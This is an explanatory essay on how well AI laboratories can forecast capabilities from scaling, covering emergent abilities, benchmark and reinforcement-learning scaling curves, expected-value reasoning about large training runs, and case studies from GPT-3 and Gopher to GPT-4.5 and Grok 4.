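Partial credit is also of limited use to a buyer. In Quanta Magazine's account of the dispute, Jason Wei replies that for tasks like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Similarly, a program with one line that doesn't compile won't run. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objects that the scoring argument doesn't let anyone predict when a given score will rise sharply. In principle, a laboratory could forecast the success rate for a single step and multiply it across all the steps, but this magnifies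 any error in the forecast. If the forecast is 0.90, give or take 0.03, the chance of finishing ten steps is between 25% and 48%.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, on a Chinese exam and on two sets of mathematical word problems stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The threshold was still there when they scored the two exams by Brier score and by the probability of the correct answer. Their 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tests, so anyone with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

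Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that neither camp had proposed. They trained small networks to add long numbers, repeating each network size with hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Around the critical sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle numbers longer than any in training and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network per size could get a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on the seed.

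The researchers found something similar in a real language model. They reset the last layer of a model with 500 million parameters 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. A model three times larger learned the format every time. These results come from toy problems and partly retrained models, so the size of the effect at the frontier is unknown. But a laboratory makes its largest run only once, so if an ability is near its threshold, a forecast has to include the chance that the model will not learn it.

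### How well researchers can forecast test scores

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from training compute because they depend on how the model rates the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed its training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. When the score compared the correct answer with the other options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%, and it fell further when each answer was marked simply right or wrong.

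Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, it answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it fails. Larger models tend to give more probability to plausible wrong options as well as to the right one, and these shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed out the jumps in LaMDA's performance in 2023, did not restore predictability.

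In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, were too noisy to use or had no trend.

Their other result matters more to a laboratory choosing its training text. Researchers have to compare models trained on different texts by their loss on a common test text, and the choice of that test text could reverse the ranking. On a set of questions about conversations, models trained on one web collection seemed to gain more from each reduction in loss than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the team measured loss on computer code instead. This is compatible with the finding that equal loss means equal ability, because that finding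 applies only to models trained on the same text.

The 39% figure describes current practice in only two projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may fix the problem. In one project, a task seemed to show no trend only because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The best evidence that forecasts can work comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and fitted

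−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers after an adjustment for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. To see how it behaves, take α = 0.2 and a score of 50%. Ten times more compute brings the score to about 65%, and ten times more again to about 76%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points. Grade-school maths problems were the hardest to predict, with an error of 5.6 points. In a separate comparison, predicting scores directly with the formula was more accurate than the usual method of forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the usual method had average errors of more than 4 points because mistakes in the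 loss forecast grew during the conversion.

Krajewski and colleagues had this success under limited conditions. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed in the main test, and did not train the models further after pretraining. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. More compute would have appeared not to help with programming, when the problem was that the training text lacked code.

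These conditions probably explain most of the difference between Apple's result and the 39%. When models have begun to succeed at a task and the recipe stays the same, their next few scores are fairly predictable, but when every pilot model fails the task, there is no trend to fit the formula to.

Other groups have forecast across larger gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of how often models solve problems in one benchmark were useful when the largest pilot model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With smaller pilots, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with about a thousandth of its compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems in that set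 could get worse with scale while the average rose smoothly.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a factor of 6.7 covers about 14 months of growth and a factor of 100 covers nearly three years. Those periods are long enough for planning the next model but short for an investment in data centres that have to pay for themselves over several generations of models.

### What reinforcement learning adds

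All these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so they need to know whether its results are predictable and worth the price.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed predictability. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) comparing training methods, and described each with an S-shaped curve:

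R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average reward on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it in a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which closely matched the curve they had predicted. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.61, the highest of the recipes they compared.

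A short comparison of training recipes could favour the one that ends up worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, notes that longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling on performance but slow the early gains.

The ceiling is hard to see in advance. With B = 1, a model has made 25% of its total gain at a third of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 75% at three times C_mid. Those three points lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At nine times C_mid, the line predicts 100%, whereas the S-curve gives 90%. At 27 times, the line gives an impossible 125% and the curve 96%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas on real runs and finds that both fit the observed data almost perfectly. Forecasts were very reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and varied more in coding and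 planning. Gains usually level off so late that most researchers can't afford enough compute to reach that point.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined how much compute the gains required by comparing two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both showed scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Letting the model use about 100 times more compute on each answer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The successor model, o3, fitted the pattern. Its score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased about 10,000 times.

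Ord also estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because the starting amount was so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%, but if the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought that xAI had already reached equal amounts with Grok 4, and that the period when reinforcement learning could grow with little effect on total compute was nearly over.

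Khatri's and Ord's findings are compatible. A curve can be perfectly predictable and still show that the next few points will take a huge amount of compute. Ord observes that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, and the straight-line formula describes the same relationship.

The million-fold figure is much less certain than the comparison behind it. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale, and his estimate multiplies several rough ratios. It also treats the exchange rate as fixed. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake one with 8 billion parameters. A better pretrained model seems to reduce the compute that later training needs, so a laboratory can't judge the two uses of compute separately. Ord was also writing when pretraining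 appeared to have stalled, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

### Compute spent on answering

Extra compute at answering time can help a model succeed at tasks it usually fails. If the model that completes a ten-step task 11% of the time makes ten independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct one, its chance of success rises to 68%. Real attempts are less independent, and many tasks have no such program. But Krajewski and colleagues found that on programming problems the benefit of repeated attempts grew with training compute. A forecast based on one attempt per problem would understate what the larger model can do.

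A laboratory pays for training once, but it or its customers pay for extra reasoning every time they use the model. Ord concluded that much of the improvement in reasoning models came from this extra reasoning, since reinforcement learning had taught them to use much longer chains of reasoning. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that bills can also rise because models now finish larger tasks, which would have taken a person longer and cost more too. A model that uses 50 times more compute to replace 50 times more human work costs no more relative to the work it replaces.

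A laboratory therefore learns little from a single score unless it also knows what the answers cost. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) says many studies find that scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of spending. If scores haven't levelled off, the score at any one budget is an unsatisfactory measure. METR also sees some reason to think that new models improve most on earlier ones at high budgets, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any budget.

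How long a model can usefully reason may depend on its training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, James Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases for a model that never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during reinforcement learning. In the first, longer reasoning stops helping at about that length, and Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 were like this. In the second, which he calls compute extrapolation, the model keeps improving with a million tokens or more. He believes that laboratories only began to master compute extrapolation within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easier in mathematics or computer security, where a model can tell whether it is making progress.

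Tillman proposes two measurements, a ceiling and a slope, both based on a model's training limit. He sets this limit at an amount of compute per task, chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used less than that amount. This keeps a single outlier task from distorting the limit. The ceiling is the multiple of the limit at which the model stops improving. The slope is the model's gain past the limit divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicted a gain of 20 points and the model gained 10, the slope is 0.5.

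A high ceiling would make a trained model worth more than its scores at ordinary compute budgets suggest, which would strengthen the case for paying to train it. It would also make forecasting harder, because a team would have to predict how the model behaves on problems far longer than any in its training. Outsiders can rarely check this, since laboratories don't publish how much compute their models used on each task during training.

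## How laboratories judge whether a large run is worth its cost

After a laboratory forecasts a larger model's loss and, less precisely, its test scores, it must decide whether to pay for the run. It weighs the cost against the benefit and the chance of achieving it. Two sensible laboratories can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

### An invented example

Suppose a training run costs 100. If scaling holds, meaning that the larger model gains the abilities its developers hoped for, the run pays 400. Otherwise it pays nothing. If *p* is the probability that scaling holds, the expected value of the run is

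400*p* − 100

The expected value is zero when the probability *p* is 25%. A laboratory that puts *p* at 20% should decline the run, because its expected value is −20, while one that puts *p* at 50% should proceed, because its expected value is +100.

Now suppose either laboratory can first buy a pilot run for 5. The pilot looks good 80% of the time if scaling holds and 30% of the time if it doesn't. For the sceptical laboratory, the chance of a good result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Scaling holds in 0.16 of that 0.40, so a good result raises the laboratory's belief from 20% to 40%. The large run is then worth 400 × 0.4 − 100 = 60. After a bad result, the laboratory skips the large run and loses only the price of the pilot. The plan is worth 0.40 × 60 − 5 = +19, which is better than doing nothing.

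A less informative pilot is worth much less. If the pilot looks good 70% of the time even when scaling fails, a good result raises the sceptic's estimate of the chance that scaling will work to only 22%, still below the 25% needed to justify the large run.

| Laboratory and pilot | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (20%), informative pilot | 40% | 7% | Run only if the pilot looks good |
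| Confident (50%), informative pilot | 73% | 22% | Run only if the pilot looks good |
| Sceptical (20%), weak pilot | 22% | 14% | Never run |
| Confident (50%), weak pilot | 53% | 40% | Always run |

Neither laboratory should pay for the weak pilot, because no result from it would change either laboratory's mind. When tests are weak, the decision depends on what each laboratory already believed.

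Pilot runs are often weak evidence of whether a large run will produce the abilities a laboratory wants. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, whether or not those abilities will appear, so a pilot judged by loss will look good either way. If the pilot is judged instead by a test that every small model fails, it will look bad either way.

The payoff is also a guess, and it matters as much as the probability. If success paid 800 instead of 400, the run would be worth +60 to the sceptical laboratory even without a pilot, and +83 if it bought the informative pilot first. Part of the payoff depends on how much it costs to answer questions with the finished model. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, argues in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a bigger model can cost less to use if it reaches an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. For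 example, a model that costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth as many tokens costs half as much per answer.

When a laboratory uses chips for a large run, it gives up whatever else they could have done. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute was serving users, so such a run would have taken over 70% of the remaining chips for about three months. Josh You thought that tying up so many chips "would be pretty irresponsible".

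### How laboratories test before they commit

Moskovitz's team tries to reduce uncertainty before Anthropic commits compute to a large run. The team weighs the cost of each experiment against its likely use in improving Claude, Anthropic's model, and some interesting questions don't justify the cost. It passes results that seem useful to the people who decide on large runs. Likewise, in the invented example, a pilot is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision.

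Engineers call experimental runs that prepare for the final one "derisking runs". Suppose a team wants to know whether to put more computer code in the training text, which Raschka gives as an example of the unglamorous work behind better pretraining. The team can train pairs of models, with and without the extra code, at several sizes. If the change saves 20% of the compute at the smallest size, 10% at ten times that compute and nothing at a hundred times, the team should leave it out of a large run, even though it looked useful at the smallest size. Moskovitz warns that controlled experiments are hard because too many things vary at once. Two changes that each help may also interfere with each other, so the team needs to test them together too.

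The invented pilot cost a twentieth of the large run, but in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs. This is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, which started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two, which gives $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion in all. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking every low value gives about $130 million, and taking every high value gives about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

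A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them what works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over the 12-month periods studied. The share MiniMax spent on final training runs, 22.6%, was more than twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Three companies are too few to establish whether followers need fewer experiments.

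Experiments also need people to design them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour, whether human or AI, quadruples while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 2.1 times, compared with four times if both quadruple. On this model, a laboratory whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, even if that leaves fewer for the final run. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute Tadepalli's general point that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

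### Stopping a run early

A laboratory can limit its losses by deciding beforehand what would make it stop. Suppose the sceptical laboratory from the example can halt its run after spending 25, and half of all failures are obvious by then. Its expected cost falls from 100 to 70, and the run's expected value rises from −20 to +10 without any pilot. This assumes the laboratory can use the freed chips for something else.

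The case for stopping gets weaker as the run goes on. Once half the money is spent, finishing costs only another 50, and a 12.5% chance of earning 400 is enough to justify it. A team can therefore be right to finish a run that it would have been wrong to start. But a team can easily use the same reasoning to excuse finishing a bad run, which is a good reason to write the rule down in advance.

Loss is the obvious measure to watch during training because the team can compare it with the forecast as the run proceeds. A departure from the forecast may indicate a fault in the data or the training procedure. But loss can match the forecast exactly even if the model lacks the abilities that justified the run.

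Pretraining is harder to divide into stages than reinforcement learning. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Patel interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that a team which discovers a serious mistake halfway through pretraining has "really messed it up". Reinforcement learning adds abilities to an existing model bit by bit, so a laboratory can use some compute, look at the result and then use more. Douglas gave OpenAI's first two reasoning models as an example. The company chose one level of compute for o1, released it, and then scaled up over the next few months to o3, which used ten times as much.

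### Why a disappointing run is hard to interpret

A large model can fall short because of bad data, a bug, a poor training recipe or a real limit on what scaling can achieve. Outsiders may see only a test score lower than they expected for the money spent, and even the developers may not know the cause. For example, an unnoticed bug might damage part of the training text and leave a model that works, but less well than it should.

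The best way to tell these explanations apart is to correct the suspected fault and train again. If the fault also appears in small models, the test is cheap. If it appears only at full size, the laboratory may have to pay for most of another large run. If a rival gets better results with similar compute, that also shows that the method had not reached its limit, but not which of the other three explanations is right.

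A laboratory's reaction to a failure therefore also depends on its earlier beliefs. Suppose a large run always disappoints if there is a real limit, and disappoints 40% of the time even if there isn't, because of bugs, data or recipe. After one failure, a laboratory that was 90% sure there was no limit should still be about 78% sure, while one that was 50% sure should drop to about 29%. With the same cost of 100 and payoff of 400, both were right to pay for the first run, which had expected values of +116 and +20. But a second attempt is worth +88 to the first laboratory and −31 to the other. A single ambiguous failure is not much evidence against a strong belief, so a confident laboratory can reasonably try again, though critics may see this as stubbornness.

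### GPT-4.5, Grok 4, Llama 4 Behemoth and Inflection

GPT-4.5 is the most informative case, because OpenAI later published its loss. The model came out in February 2025 to widespread disappointment, which seemed to support headlines that scaling was over. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to produce GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

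The loss record that OpenAI released 21 months later suggests that GPT-4.5's pretraining had worked. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the model reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came much later. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than earlier models, but the improvement was worth less than OpenAI had presumably hoped.

A cheaper way to improve models appeared at about the time the run ended. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and that researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models around that September. It estimates that these techniques let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a laboratory spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same result. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited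 data, and it varies between benchmarks.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that compare models on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 also fits the view that OpenAI and its rivals had found a better way to spend additional money.

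In the invented example, scaling either holds and pays 400 or fails and pays nothing. GPT-4.5 seems to have been a third case, in which scaling held but the payoff shrank during the run. A better forecast of the model's loss would not have protected OpenAI from this. OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the new kind of training, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time or too many experiments on such a large model. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore knows how good GPT-4.5 would have been with that training.

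The reasons Grok 4 disappointed are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $500 million to train, slightly more than its estimate for GPT-4.5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Rivals reached a similar level with smaller models, which supports this explanation. But xAI had also spent unusually heavily on reinforcement learning, perhaps as much as on pretraining. Grok 4's scores alone can't show which stage gave poor value, or whether a better training method would have put it well ahead of rivals with the same compute.

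Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as another model that used a lot of compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies. It used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, which most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 did not. Like Grok 4, it shows that more compute alone doesn't guarantee a lead. It is weak evidence of a limit to scaling, because comparing its benchmark scores with rivals' scores doesn't show how Meta's own recipe improved as its models got larger.

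Inflection, a startup, had the most dramatic collapse but is the weakest evidence of the four, because a company can train a good model and still fail to find customers. Its failure as a business is weak evidence of how its models improved with compute. In March 2024 Microsoft hired one of its cofounders and most of its staff, nine months after leading a $1.3 billion investment round in the company. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* emphasises that 22,000 H100 chips had not been enough to save it. Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the older A100 chips. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so Inflection had over two and a half times the computing power of that cluster, and a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain its fall.

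### Waiting for cheaper methods

A laboratory may do better to delay a large run even if it expects the run to succeed. Patel asked Douglas why Anthropic had been spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning when it spent hundreds of millions on the base model. Douglas compared the decision to space travel, where a ship that leaves later with better engines can overtake one that left early, so it may be better to improve the engines first.

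To include this choice in the invented example, suppose the same run will cost 50 instead of 100 in a year. If a rival does the run in the meantime, everyone learns whether scaling holds, but a latecomer can then earn only 100.

For the confident laboratory, running now is worth +100. Waiting is worth +150 if no rival moves but only +25 if one does, because the rival's run fails half the time and the laboratory makes a profit of only 50 by following a successful one. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival moving is below 40%. The sceptical laboratory should wait whether or not a rival moves, because running now loses 20, while waiting is worth +30 if no rival moves and +10 if one does. Waiting is better for this laboratory because it learns whether scaling holds before it spends anything.

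Training has become much cheaper for a given result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 had used about five times that amount in 2025. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. If he is right, delaying a large run by a year will save more than it did in the past.

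backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic had not simply moved the compute to a later stage. But McCandlish said "most" models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Large runs may still be necessary at the very top.

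Better algorithms also come from expensive research. Anthropic's final runs may be fairly small, but its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to You. A laboratory that waits without doing its own experiments depends on learning from others. Denain and Wu list several ways this can happen, including publications, rumours and training on a leading model's output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's output, saying that it extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. Waiting therefore saves much more for a company that can copy than for one at the frontier that has to pay for the discoveries itself.

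Competition limits how long a company at the frontier can wait. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have delayed GPT-5 by another year in the hope of releasing a much larger model. But Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI released a smaller model with more reinforcement learning in August 2025 and left the next big increase in pretraining for later. This compromise was possible only because reinforcement learning was cheaper to scale in the meantime.

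OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the delay did not prevent further progress. How much money the delay saved is harder to estimate, because OpenAI published the dates and losses of its models but not the compute used to train them. Raschka has said he would still love to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates.

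## How product releases and published results change beliefs about scaling

A laboratory can learn from a rival's large training run without paying for its own. The evidence is incomplete, because a release shows what a model can do but seldom how much compute, data or failed work went into it. Companies have reacted strongly to releases that revealed little about scaling and barely reacted to one that revealed a lot.

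### What a release can change

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. He thought scientists were about halfway to solving a problem once they knew it had an answer. Branwen quotes the passage in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when considering what other laboratories might do after GPT-3.

Besides proving that something is possible, a release can let people who don't read research papers judge it for themselves, show that customers will pay, and make rivals afraid of losing existing business. These effects often occur together but change different parts of the decision. In the invented example from the previous section, a run cost 100 and paid 400 if scaling held, and the sceptical laboratory put the chance of that at 20%. The table starts from those figures and changes one thing at a time.

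| What the release does | What changes | Value of running compared with not running |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Chance 20%, payoff 400 | −20 |
| Proves that a similar model works | Chance rises to 40% | +60 |
| Lets a doubtful chief executive try it and come round to the view of the company's optimists | Chance rises to 50% | +100 |
| Shows that customers will pay twice as much as expected | Payoff rises to 800 | +60 |
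| Makes the company fear that a successful rival would take 150 of its existing business | Not running now loses 30 on average | +10 |

In the last two rows, the laboratory goes ahead with the run although it still thinks scaling will probably fail. In the last row, it also expects the run to lose money, but it expects to lose more by staying out. An outsider who sees a laboratory start a large run therefore can't tell whether it has changed its mind about scaling.

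### Kevin Scott's email to Microsoft's leaders

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described changing his mind in an email to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's cofounder Bill Gates. Outsiders seldom get to read such accounts, but this one became public in 2024 as evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft concern over Google’s lead drove OpenAI investment* (2024), the email was released after news organisations including the New York Times and Bloomberg had pressed for more public access to the case.

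Much of the exchange *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is still redacted, but the visible part explains why Scott was worried. He had dismissed the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to build the most impressive game-playing program, and he now called that a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

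Scott's example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design but still took about six months to train the large version, which has only 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure wasn't up to the task. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. He could see the results in Google's products. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

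Scott changed his mind because his own company had struggled to copy a rival's result while the rival's products were improving. The visible text contains no scaling law or forecast of what a larger model might do. His account also qualifies Wiener's point, because Microsoft knew that BERT was possible and how Google had designed it, but still needed half a year to do the remaining work.

Nadella replied the same day, copying in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. He wrote that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following month. Confino (2024) says the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. But Nadella's wording suggests that he already favoured the plan, and Scott was writing to persuade. The email is good evidence of why Scott changed his mind, but we can infer less from it about why Microsoft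 invested.

### GPT-3 as a paper and as a product

OpenAI released GPT-3 twice in 2020, first as a research paper and then as something people could use, and the two releases got very different responses. The paper came out in late May without a company blog post. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and built a bot with it, accurately described GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2" and found the paper dull for that reason. To someone who took the strong scaling hypothesis seriously, the absence of any new idea was the most interesting thing about it.

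On June 11, OpenAI (2020) invited people to request access to an API that lets developers' programs send text to its models and get a continuation back. The API was the company's first commercial product, according to *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020). OpenAI began admitting selected users in July. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the response on social media as close to awe and quoted a developer who felt he was "seeing the future". One user took only three hours to build an app that simulated conversations with historical figures, according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020).

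OpenAI had published the evidence on loss and benchmark scores in May, so the July users had no new measurements of scaling, but they could put their own questions to the model. Branwen thought the standard tests had missed most of what was new about GPT-3, and that its scores gave readers no reason to expect such varied and funny writing. If he was right, the July reaction was partly a correction, because the demonstrations contained information that the paper's graphs did not.

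People could agree that GPT-3 was remarkable and still disagree about what it showed and whether to build a bigger model. When the developer Kevin Lacker tested whether GPT-3 could pass for a person, it gave many impressive answers but also wrote that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hype "way too much". MIT Technology Review described GPT-3 in a headline as both shockingly good and "completely mindless", and predicted that it would bring true intelligence no closer.

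### Two forecasts of what rivals would do

The researcher Andy Jones predicted in 2020 that GPT-3 would, within months, trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $15 million, including staff. Jones argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each afford a $1 billion project, because each was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and about as much again on capital investment.

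Nine months later nobody had announced anything close to that size, and Jones conceded that progress had fallen well short of expectations. GPT-3 had changed Jones's outlook so much that Jones mistook an unusual reaction for a typical one. Persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than Jones had thought. Jones still saw a substantial chance that a model ten times larger would appear within 18 months, but thought one 100 times larger very unlikely in that time.

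The revised forecast did fairly well. About a year after Jones made it, Google announced PaLM, which was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute. The original forecast was badly wrong about timing, though less so than GPT-4's release date suggested. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about two years after Jones first wrote, but did not release it until March 2023. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 60 to 70 times GPT-3's. The first project of roughly the predicted size therefore took years instead of months, and it came from OpenAI rather than from a rival surprised by GPT-3.

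Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race. On October 26, 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen found that no new model had come near GPT-3. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model that predated GPT-3. Branwen also considered whether DeepMind or Google Brain might be building an equivalent in secret, and answered that they had the hardware, money and people but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did.

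DeepMind began training Gopher within weeks of that check. According to an appendix to *Scaling Language Models*, the run took 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind puts the compute at 6.3 × 10²³ operations, twice the figure for GPT-3, although its count includes some repeated calculations that the GPT-3 figure leaves out. The company announced the model a year later, on December 8, 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Until then, anyone who judged DeepMind's beliefs by its published models would have concluded that GPT-3 had little effect on them.

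The delay may have had innocent causes, since the Gopher paper contains long studies of bias and other harms, which take time. But the delay misled observers about the speed of progress as well as about DeepMind's intentions. In a discussion of *DeepMind’s Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, one commenter noticed the training date and pointed out that the improvement looked gradual over the 18 months between the two announcements, but abrupt if DeepMind had trained Gopher only a few months after OpenAI trained GPT-3.

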